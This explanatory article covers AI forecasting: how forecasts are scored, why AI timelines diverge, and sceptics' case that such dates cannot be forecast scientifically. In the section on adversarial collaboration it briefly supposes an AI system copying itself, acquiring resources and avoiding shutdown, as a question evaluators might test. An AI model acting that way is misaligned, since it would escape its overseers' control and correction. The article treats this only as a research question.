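# Whether AI forecasting can become a mature science: why experts disagree and how a track record could be built

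## How forecasts are scored and what a mature forecasting field has

AI forecasting is the practice of making dated or probabilistic predictions about what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do, when they will be able to do it, and how the economy and society will change as a result. The phrase sometimes means using AI to predict other things, such as elections, which is a separate subject. The best-known forecasts give a date for AI that matches humans at most intellectual work. These dates lie decades apart, and nobody can check them yet. Whether the field can still become a science, as weather forecasting did, depends first on what it means to check a forecast, which meteorologists have argued about since the 1880s.

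### What AI forecasters predict

Some AI forecasts are about a number that anyone can look up a few months later. Entrants in the yearly survey behind AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* predict AI systems' scores on named tests, such as SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) and Cybench (hacking exercises), and how prominent AI will become in public opinion. Other forecasts are about AI's effects. The monthly panel behind Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) has answered questions on robotics, the economy, security and AI research. Its members include AI scientists, economists and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-range questions).

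In AI forecasting, a timeline is a forecast of when a stated level of AI will arrive, usually given as a probability distribution over years. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) produced such a distribution by surveying 2,778 AI researchers. Half of those who answered the main question named the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level AI, and the other half gave the chance that it would exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. Newspapers quote the year in which the averaged curve passes 50%. This year is the median, so a panel with a median of 2042 gives even odds that human-level AI arrives later, possibly much later.

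Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that matches people at most cognitive work, but its exact definition is less clear. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, lists eight related definitions, ranging from systems that do most economically valuable work at human level to systems that automate AI research. The review also distinguishes between when an ability first exists, perhaps inside one company, when it is widely deployed, and when it measurably changes society. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

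AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are asked to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore tasks such as jury service, where being human is itself an advantage. A separate group is asked about the full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the 50% dates from the latest round as 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for all occupations, even though the two questions look almost equivalent, since occupations consist of tasks. A forecast of "human-level AI" therefore means very little without its definition.

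### Settling a question

Resolving a forecast question means settling it as true, false or a number, under rules written in advance. "AI will transform programming by 2028" can't be resolved, because two honest people could disagree in 2028 about whether it had happened. A usable version specifies the test, the score, the closing date, where the official result will appear, and what happens if the test changes or disappears.

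Forecasts about AGI show what happens without such rules. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), from the Romanian outlet Playtech, reports that the publication Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026. Using a single definition of AGI, 22.3% said it already exists and 3.9% said nobody can ever build it. The sample is small and the percentages are rough, but waiting will not by itself settle a forecast when experts cannot agree on whether it has already come true.

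Strict rules also have a drawback. Sarma and colleagues point out that a forecasting platform has to choose concrete criteria for AGI, and that these are narrower than what most people mean by the term. Narrower criteria are easier to meet, and that alone probably makes the AGI dates forecast on platforms earlier than those given in surveys.

### Scoring probabilities

The usual score for a probability comes from the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that forecasters were tempted to play the marking system, and to forecast something other than what they thought would happen. He proposed a score that removes the temptation. For yes/no questions the modern version, as in University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores*, is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

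Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

N is the number of questions, f is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better.

Suppose two forecasters consider whether an AI system will pass a certain test by December, and it does. The forecaster who gave this 10% scores (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81. The one who gave it 60% scores (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16. Had the system failed, they would have scored 0.01 and 0.36, so one question says little about either of them, and only the average over many questions is worth much. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 whatever happens. (Brier's original formula adds up the squared gaps for "yes" and for "no", which gives exactly twice the modern figure and a worst score of 2.)

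Because the score squares the error, a forecaster expects the lowest, and therefore best, score when she states the probability she believes. If she believes an event has probability p and states q, her expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which equals (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Her choice of q affects only the first term, which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. If she believes 70%, she expects a score of 0.21 for saying 70%, 0.25 for saying 50% and 0.30 for saying 100%.

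A rule that used the plain gap, without squaring it, would reward exaggeration. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying so, but only 0.30 for saying 100%. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if the honest answer has the best expected score. Brier wrote that a forecaster is "fooling nobody but himself" if he puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them.

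### Calibration, and telling likely from unlikely

Two different abilities go into a Brier score. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies: events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. The other ability is sorting, or giving higher probabilities to the events that do turn out more often. Meteorologists have a shared guide to these matters, WMO's *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research* (WMO is the World Meteorological Organization), in which calibration goes by the name "reliability" and sorting, confusingly, by the name "resolution". The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the score splits into parts:

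Brier score = calibration error − sorting + uncertainty

Calibration error is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often events given that probability happened. Sorting is the average squared gap between those frequencies and the overall frequency. Uncertainty depends only on the events. For example, if 30 of 100 events happen, the uncertainty term is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for any set of forecasts.

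| Forecaster | Stated probability | Events that happened | Calibration error | Sorting | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% on all 100 | 30 of 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| B | 10% on 50, 50% on 50 | 5 of 50, 25 of 50 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| C | 30% on 50, 70% on 50 | 5 of 50, 25 of 50 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

Forecasters A and C have the same score, although A is perfectly calibrated and knows nothing about any particular question, while C separates the questions as well as B does but states every probability 20 points too high. Once C's record is long enough to show the error, C can subtract 20 points and match B. A can improve only by learning something about the subject. Brier found a case like C's in a series of 85 rain forecasts: the stated probabilities were related to how often it rained, but he concluded that the forecaster should adjust the scale. Forecasting platforms often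 advertise good calibration, but on its own it is weak evidence of insight.

### Why a score needs a baseline

A low Brier score may also mean only that the questions were easy. Forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, an example in the WMO guide, takes no great talent. Hence the need for a baseline, a simple rule such as "no change" or "the trend continues" that anyone could apply to the same questions. Skill is accuracy beyond that of the baseline:

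Skill score = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ baseline's Brier score)

A perfect forecaster gets a skill score of 1, one who only equals the baseline gets 0, and one who does worse gets a negative number. Brier's paper has a worked example of ten rain forecasts, in which it rained three times. The forecaster scored 0.19 on Brier's original scale, and a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42, so the skill score is 1 − 0.19/0.42, or about 0.55. But ten forecasts are far too few to trust that result. According to the WMO guide, skill scores are unstable in small samples, and rarer events need larger samples.

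Whether a forecaster appears skilled can depend on the choice of baseline. Scores on AI tests mostly rise, so "no change" is an easy baseline to beat. Suppose a forecaster has a Brier score of 0.15, "no change" has 0.45 and "the trend continues" has 0.15 (again invented figures). Her skill is 0.67 relative to "no change" but zero relative to "the trend continues".

The classic case of a missing baseline dates from 1884. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, recounts how Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast, from March to May of that year, whether conditions in 18 districts of the central and eastern United States favoured tornadoes. Most forecasts covered eight hours. Pooled, they came out as follows:

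| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 2,708 times (28 + 2,680) out of 2,803, or 96.6%. Two months after he published, G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal that the method contained a "serious fallacy". Anyone who said "no tornado" every time would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%.

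Finley was very good at distinguishing when tornadoes were more likely. They occurred in 28% of the cases in which he forecast one and in 0.9% of the cases in which he did not. But his forecasts were poorly calibrated. Read as yes-or-no statements, they amount to probabilities of 100% and 0%, which give a skill score of −0.86 against "no tornado". If he had given probabilities of 28% and 0.9% for the same cases, his score would have been about +0.16. He could not have known those two figures in advance, but a scored record would have brought him close to them.

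Critics soon offered better measures. Gilbert subtracted the hits that Finley could have expected by luck (about two) and gave him a score of 0.216 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The philosopher C. S. Peirce took the share of tornadoes that Finley correctly forecast, subtracted the share of quiet periods for which he raised a false alarm, and got 0.523. A forecaster who always says "no tornado" scores zero on both measures.

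Someone who has predicted every January that AGI would not arrive within the year has an almost perfect record by most definitions of AGI, but that record gives no information about when AGI will arrive.

### Five tests of maturity

Sarma and colleagues call the infrastructure of AI forecasting immature, citing, among other problems, a lack of resolved forecasts and of independent validation for its influential models. Their criticisms and the lessons of weather verification suggest five tests of a field's maturity. These tests are a working list rather than an established standard, and a field may pass one on questions about next year but fail it on questions about 2045.

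1. The field has agreed targets. Forecasters answer the same question, and strangers who apply its resolution rules reach the same result. Finley counted a tornado only if the path of a funnel cloud lay clearly within the district during the forecast period. AI forecasters have comparable rules for test scores, though Sarma and colleagues note that leading tests often reach saturation within two years, the point at which top scores are so high that a test no longer separates systems.

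2. It has many resolved forecasts. Raw numbers can deceive here: Finley's 2,803 forecasts covered only 51 cases of a tornado. Ten questions that all turn on the release of one AI model likewise hold much less evidence than ten unrelated ones. A hindcast, which is a test of a method on past data using only what forecasters knew at the time, can add cases, but its designer already knows how the story ended.

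3. Its forecasters show skill over a baseline. The baseline should be the best simple rule available, and someone should fix it before the results come in.

4. People without a stake do the scoring. Finley marked his own work and picked the measure, and outsiders could correct him only because he had published his counts. Sarma and colleagues want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Practice is mixed so far. The research group Epoch AI wrote its review of the 2025 survey, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, jointly with AI Digest, which had released the survey, and with the AI Futures Project, whose staff had competed in it.

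5. Its methods improve through feedback. Forecasters find out where they went wrong, change the method and then score better on new questions. Weather forecasters can go round this loop every day. A researcher who gave a median of 2042 in the latest AI Impacts survey, which went out in December 2024, may have to wait eighteen years or more to go round it once.

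## Why AI forecasters do not agree

Published timelines for advanced AI run from 2027 to the end of the century. The table below gives the latest from five groups. AI Impacts collected its answers in December 2024 but published them in September 2026, and its figures here come from Portfolio. The figures for Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast and build a track record, come from Sarma and colleagues. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the November view of the AI Futures Project, the small group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. The date for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, comes from its chief executive, Sam Altman, as reported in HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026).

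| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Central date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | HLMI: unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2042 | Feasibility only; adoption may come later |
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2098 | Feasibility only |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AI on sale outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of tasks, at no more than five times the human cost | 2050 | It happens before 2100 (80% chance) |
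| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047 | The same |
| Metaculus | 2025 | The site's criteria for "weak" and "strong" AGI | About 2030 | None reported |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | The company has an automated AI researcher | March 2028 | An internal goal |

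The conditions affect how these dates compare. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gives a median of 2050 only if AGI arrives this century, which the panel considers 80% likely. The unconditional median is the year by which the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8). The panel puts the conditional probability at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the unconditional median falls somewhere in the later 2050s. This estimate is rough because medians from a whole panel do not combine exactly.

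Altman's date is a goal, not a probability. He added that OpenAI might fail completely to reach it, although The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) quotes the company a year later as "making strong progress" towards it. Sarma and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that some other laboratory leaders had forecast AGI within one to four years.

### Different events

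The AI Futures Project's forecast concerns one kind of work inside one company. The Forecasting Research Institute's covers every desk job, and the AI Impacts definition also includes physical work. A laboratory could hand its research over to AI in 2027 while plumbers kept working as before, and all three forecasts might then turn out about right.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists several other things that people mean by a timeline, such as the number of years until AI affects the physical world or until human decisions can no longer change the outcome. He thinks there are good reasons to care about all of them.

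It also matters who decides whether the event has happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's question resolves when more than half of its panel agrees that AGI exists, and a panel can take years to agree.

The Institute's experts evidently think that AI can transform the economy before it reaches AGI, that is, before it outperforms professionals in every occupation. The panel also rated AI's impact on a scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised for ranking technologies. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would rank with electricity as a technology of the century, and another 35% that it would rank higher still. Yet their chance of AGI by 2039 is only about 20% (a quarter of the 80%).

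Other experts expect AI's effects on society to lag behind its abilities. According to HotNews.ro, Malcolm Murray, who helped write the *International AI Safety Report*, told the Guardian that people were beginning to realise how much real-world inertia would delay complete social change.

### Wording

Rewording a question can move the answer by decades, even when the event it describes barely changes. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median forecast was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2116 for the full automation of labour. This 69-year gap shrank to 56 years in the next round, but the two questions are nearly equivalent, so even the smaller gap is very hard to explain as a considered view.

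According to Portfolio, AI Impacts does not know why the gap between the answers about tasks and occupations is so large, but suggests that the different definitions and phrasing may account for part of it. This is a guess, but the word "occupation" may make people picture a particular surgeon or judge and all the odd things that person does in a week, while "task" suggests something short and tidy. The two answers come from separate groups within one survey, so a difference in expertise is unlikely to explain the gap.

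Headlines usually report the HLMI figure. Grace (2022), who leads the AI Impacts surveys, reported a median HLMI date of 2059 in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* and acknowledged that the calculation "biasedly" left out the answers on full automation. She pointed out that the omitted question had produced much later dates in 2016, so the same survey could also support a reassuring headline.

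Even when the definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the same, forecasters give different dates depending on whether AI Impacts asks them for years (the fixed-probability framing) or for probabilities (the fixed-year framing). Someone with a settled view would give the same probability curve either way. Suppose a researcher in 2025 says that HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2045, but answers 30% when a colleague asks for the chance within 20 years. Both answers are about the same year, so they cannot both be her view.

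Sarma and colleagues estimate that such framings shift forecasts by ten to fifteen years when the definition stays the same. Because AI Impacts averages the answers from both framings, its published median depends partly on the mix of the two. The eight-year difference between a median of 2042 and one of 2050 is smaller than the framing effect.

Changes over time are somewhat more reliable than the dates themselves if the wording stays the same. AI Impacts has kept its questions nearly constant, and its median HLMI date went from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. Zhang and colleagues changed many questions in their 2019 follow-up, including the definition of HLMI, so AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) treats much of their data as not directly comparable.

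Although the wording stayed steady, the median date for full automation moved 48 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, from 2164 to 2116. The sample is also limited. In the latest round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. It believes that the sample underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who see new systems first, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which it draws its names.

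### Methods

The choice of method can matter as much as the choice of question. In 2021 Karnofsky, in *AI Timelines*, compared several ways of forecasting "transformative AI", by which he meant AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. Holden Karnofsky was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that had produced many of the underlying reports. He read the results as follows:

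| Method | By 2036 | Around mid-century | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | About 20% | About 50% by 2060 | About 70% |
| Biological anchors | Over 10% | About 50% by 2055 | About 80% |
| Semi-informative priors | 8% | 13% by 2060 | 20% |
| Karnofsky's own estimate | Over 10% | About 50% by 2060 | About 67% |

Forecasters who use biological anchors take the human brain as a guide to how large a model must be to do the most difficult human work. They then estimate the price of training one and when somebody could afford it. Forecasters who use semi-informative priors ignore how the technology works. They consider only how long people have tried to build such AI, how many researchers and how much computing power they have put in, and the fact that they have not yet succeeded.

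The two methods' probabilities for the event happening by 2100 differ by 60 percentage points, although one person compiled both figures for roughly the same event. They differ because of what each method counts as evidence. A forecaster who trusts the comparison with the brain can treat past failures as unsurprising, since nobody could afford a large enough model. A forecaster who distrusts it has little evidence to go on besides those failures.

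Agreement between methods can also mislead. Lifland and colleagues used half a dozen methods to forecast when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive, and all the results fall within about a year and a half of each other. One method extends the recent trend in "research taste", the ability to choose experiments worth running, and gives July or September 2027. Another extends the productivity gains that staff at an AI company report, and gives mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to cases that match the latest evidence on the pace of progress, gives February 2027.

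However, these methods are far from independent. The research-taste calculation is a simplified version of the full model, and several of the others use inputs from the same company over the same few months. If that company's recent progress was unusual, most of the methods will be wrong together.

### Beliefs about how AI will progress

Forecasters who share a definition and a method may still disagree about how AI works. One long-running dispute is whether developers can reach AGI by scaling up current methods with more computing power and data. In a Cybernews poll reported by Playtech, 52.4% of respondents thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods are enough, and 26.2% thought they might be.

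This belief separates early from late forecasters less than one might expect. In the same poll, 66% said that AGI already exists or will arrive within five years. The two groups add up to more than 118%, so if everyone answered both questions, at least 18% of the researchers hold both views. These researchers either expect the breakthrough soon or think it has already happened.

By late 2026 forecasters were arguing more about how much AI speeds up the making of better AI. The AI Futures Project has changed its dates in both directions over this question. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the group had come to expect less help from AI before that point. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the median forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher in the group,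 from late 2029 to mid-2028.

A larger revision followed in November. METR, an independent organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to The Indian Express, METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of tests had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

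Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of that speedup below 4%. Lifland's own median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

Whether the revision is right depends on whether the acceleration compounds. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the study, infers the effect on researchers from the doubling. AI capabilities grow through more computing power for training and better algorithms. If each supplied half of the earlier growth, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for total growth to double (from 1 + 1 to 1 + 3). Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

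Better algorithms in turn require researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, the two matter equally and progress grows with the square root of labour, so making progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. She raises this to perhaps ten times because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated their own productivity gain at about twelvefold, which is consistent with her figure, though people are poor judges of their own productivity.

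If today's AI multiplies research labour by ten, better AI should multiply it by more, and a naive extrapolation then reaches superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work) within a year. By the same calculation, though, AI's contribution has to keep growing just to hold progress at its new rate, because ideas get harder to find. Forecasters who give early dates think AI will improve fast enough to overcome this effect, but a year of data from one company is too little to show whether they are right.

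Outsiders cannot study much of the evidence for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to read it. Access also affects what forecasters can conclude from model scores. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looks only at publicly released models can argue for a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change of pace, but he thinks the scores of Anthropic's internal models rule this out.

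Forecasts are very sensitive to this one belief. *TasteVal* (2026) describes a test in which AI systems and human experts choose and run experiments. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got 2.3 times as much out of its computing power as the experts did, with a confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Putting the measured trend into the AI Futures Project's model moves the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. But the tasks were easy to check and gave quick feedback, unlike much real research, so a sceptic could accept the measurement without changing the date.

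### A search for the cruxes

If beliefs like these keep forecasters from agreeing, it should help to find out which evidence would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this after months of debate in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had failed to bring experts and superforecasters into agreement. It ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together on the question that divides them. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024).

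The 22 participants disagreed about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100. The concerned group, made up of experts on the subject, gave a median of 20%, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%.

Together they looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change participants' estimates of the risk. Each participant stated how likely a given answer was and what they would believe about 2100 if that answer proved correct. The researchers used these figures to calculate how much the answer to each question would narrow the gap between the groups on average. A question scores badly if the surprising answer is very unlikely, or if both groups would change their estimates in the same direction.

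One of the best questions was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the roughly 20-point gap between the groups. Neither group moved far towards the other during the study.

The two groups were much closer about the distant future. When they considered a wider set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave 30% and the concerned group 40%. Much of the disagreement seems to be about speed, so the study is relevant to timelines even though it was about risk. The 5% is weak evidence about experts in general, because the study had only 22 participants, whom the Institute had chosen for their disagreement. Several cruxes together might also close more of the gap than one. Still, the result suggests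 that evidence from the next few years will leave many of these disagreements unresolved.

### A question without a discipline

Karnofsky argued in 2021 that AI forecasting, unlike an established science, had no field of its own where a dispute like this would belong, and that no job or credential made anyone an expert on the whole question. Comparing AI models with brains takes knowledge of neuroscience as well as AI, judging whether economic growth could explode takes economics, and estimating from the record of past attempts takes philosophy and probability theory.

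He did not think AI researchers could fill the gap alone. He wrote that relying on them would be like asking solar panel or oil companies to forecast climate change. AI researchers have some of the relevant knowledge, but building a technology is a different activity from forecasting it.

Karnofsky also doubted that forecasting transformative AI suits an academic field. Political scientists study how governments and voters interact, and economists explain recessions. This forecasting seemed to him more like predicting who will win an election or betting on next month's prices, work that has no natural place in universities. He noted that climate science is an exception, since it is an academic field that puts a great deal of effort into forecasts. This exception is important because it shows that a discipline can both explain a system and predict it.

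Much of the infrastructure that he found lacking has since appeared. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same panel every month, and METR has examined a leading company from the inside. Economists have also become involved. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) compares the forecasts of academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public. Its authors include staff of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities.

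Sarma and colleagues found most AI forecasting research in blogs, discussion forums and forecasting platforms, and little in indexed academic journals. Lifland and colleagues published their November forecast as a newsletter five days after METR's report and warned that the modelling might contain errors. Publishing quickly is useful when the subject changes this fast, but it means that readers get the forecast before anyone outside the group has checked it.

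### What remains once the definition is fixed

A common definition brings some groups' forecasts close together. Under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI, the medians of experts and superforecasters are only three years apart. The typical expert is still very uncertain about the date, giving a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, assuming AGI comes this century. But this wide range is uncertainty within one forecast, so two people who both hold that forecast agree even though each is unsure of the date.

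Groups also agree more when the event is near and easy to measure. In April and May 2026, the Institute asked experts, superforecasters and the public about METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The median forecast for the time horizon at an 80% success rate by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. When asked what year it would reach eight hours, superforecasters gave 2028, experts 2030 and the public 2037. Both questions use the same measure, so the wider spread must come from different views of how fast the time horizon will keep growing.

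The widest gap is between the Institute's experts and the AI Futures Project. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will exist before 2028. The Institute's definition of AGI requires no more ability than this, yet its experts give AGI only about a 20% chance of existing by 2039. The definition also includes a cost limit and requires a panel's agreement, but these conditions could hardly explain more than a few years of the gap. The experts answered before METR's report came out, and the report may have changed some of their minds.

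Sharing the latest evidence does not remove the disagreement either. thezvi and the AI Futures Project read the same METR report and used the same definition of a superhuman AI researcher, but the AI Futures Project thinks one is likely to arrive in 2027, while thezvi puts the probability at somewhat under 50%. Those two views are fairly close, but Sarma and colleagues describe people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, who reach very different conclusions about timelines.

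Most of the dates near the end of the century come from the question about occupations, so they are excluded if we compare only forecasts of AI that can do nearly all intellectual work. Forecasters still disagree by roughly two decades about when that AI will arrive. Some think it may well arrive before 2030, while others give a median around 2050 or later.

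## The view that AI timelines cannot be forecast scientifically

If people who use the same definition and have read the same evidence still disagree by two decades, the evidence may be too weak to support a date. Sceptics who take this view regard a timeline as an opinion expressed as a number and doubt that more surveys or better models will make it a measurement.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, made the case in detail in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They were writing about the probability that AI will cause human extinction, not the date when AGI will arrive. They don't object to such forecasts as academic work, but they do object to governments relying on them, because a government owes an explanation to the people whose freedom it restricts.

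### Three grounds for a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can try to persuade a doubter only with past frequencies, a theory, or her own judgement.

Estimating a probability from past frequencies requires a reference class, a set of earlier cases similar enough to count. Car insurers have plenty of similar cases. Their estimate of one driver's risk might vary by 20% depending on which other drivers they compare him with, which is accurate enough for their business. Reference classes are harder to find for political events. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research gave rise to the term "superforecaster", pointed out that no country had ever left the euro when people were forecasting a Greek exit, but that an exit could be classed as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For extinction caused by AI, people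 have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think that none of these helps with the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones. They can extrapolate from these to estimate how often large impacts happen, and they can use physics to estimate roughly how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. AI forecasters have no comparable theory. Narayanan and Kapoor single out the assumption behind biological anchors, that AGI would need about as much computation as a human brain, and call it far more tenuous than anything in asteroid modelling.

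That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". Their evidence is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, which they consider the best exercise of its kind. The middle half of its AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%, and three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. Participants also wrote down their reasons, in which Narayanan and Kapoor found few quantitative models and mostly speculation that anyone might offer.

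### Whether a good record can vouch for a guess

A forecaster who cannot explain her probability estimate may still ask people to trust it because of her track record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply with a thought experiment. Forecaster F always states the true probability of an event. Forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1%, so he overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, F and G differ on only one question in a hundred. F's Brier score is better by about 0.0000003 per question on average, while luck moves the score on a single question by about 0.3. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take around a trillion questions to be 95% sure that F gets a better score than G.

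The figure of a trillion questions assumes that F and G answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, most of the luck cancels out and about 100,000 would be enough. But no human forecaster has a record that long, so a good record on ordinary questions cannot show that someone's estimate of a very small risk is right.

This argument hardly applies to timelines, because the probabilities in dispute are not tiny. If one forecaster regularly says 50% where another says 15%, and one of them is right, about twenty unrelated questions are usually enough to show which. Forecasts of AGI's arrival date are hard to test because AGI arrives only once and the wait may be long.

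Some researchers try to avoid waiting for outcomes by using reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. It worked as well as ordinary scoring on questions about the effects of Covid-19 policies. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it would work on questions where effort doesn't bring forecasters closer to the truth, since they could score well by staying near the last published median. This doubt also applies to AI timelines, since the median forecasts are widely known.

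### Breaking a single event into parts

The objection about reference classes also applies to arrival dates, but less strongly. Nothing like human extinction has happened before, whereas researchers have often set out to build a technology and then succeeded or failed. Forecasters who use semi-informative priors rely on this history, but they still have to judge which past efforts are comparable.

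The usual reply is that forecasts about parts of a one-off event can draw on past cases and be checked within a few years. For example, a forecaster can predict how much computing power companies will buy, what it will cost, how long a task AI systems can complete, and how much of their own research AI companies will hand over to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this. They write that forecasting AI milestones is "more achievable and meaningful" than forecasting extinction, and that someone who has predicted past milestones well will probably do well on later ones.

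However, the parts add up to a date only if the forecaster knows that the list is complete. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, distinguish between grind, which is progress through work and money, and insight, which needs a new idea. People predict grind fairly well. Predicted release dates for video games are often too optimistic but seldom absurd, even though making a game is creative work. Insight is harder to predict, and mathematicians seldom try to say when someone will solve a major problem. Armstrong and Sotala therefore accept a forecast based on grind only if the forecaster has shown that grind is enough. About half the researchers in the Cybernews poll think that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. If they are right, forecasters could predict computing power and test scores perfectly and still not know when AGI will arrive.

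### Ninety-five old predictions

Armstrong and Sotala also examined past predictions of AI. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had collected 257 predictions made since 1950 from the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He took the midpoint if the author gave a range, the year by which the author thought AI had a 50% chance of arriving if there was one, and the median expert's answer if the prediction summarised several opinions.

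Psychologists have found that experts judge well when a task repeats, when they soon learn whether they were right, and when they can break the problem down. Predicting AI timelines meets neither of the first two conditions, and many forecasters had not tried to break the problem down, so there was reason to expect their predictions to be poor.

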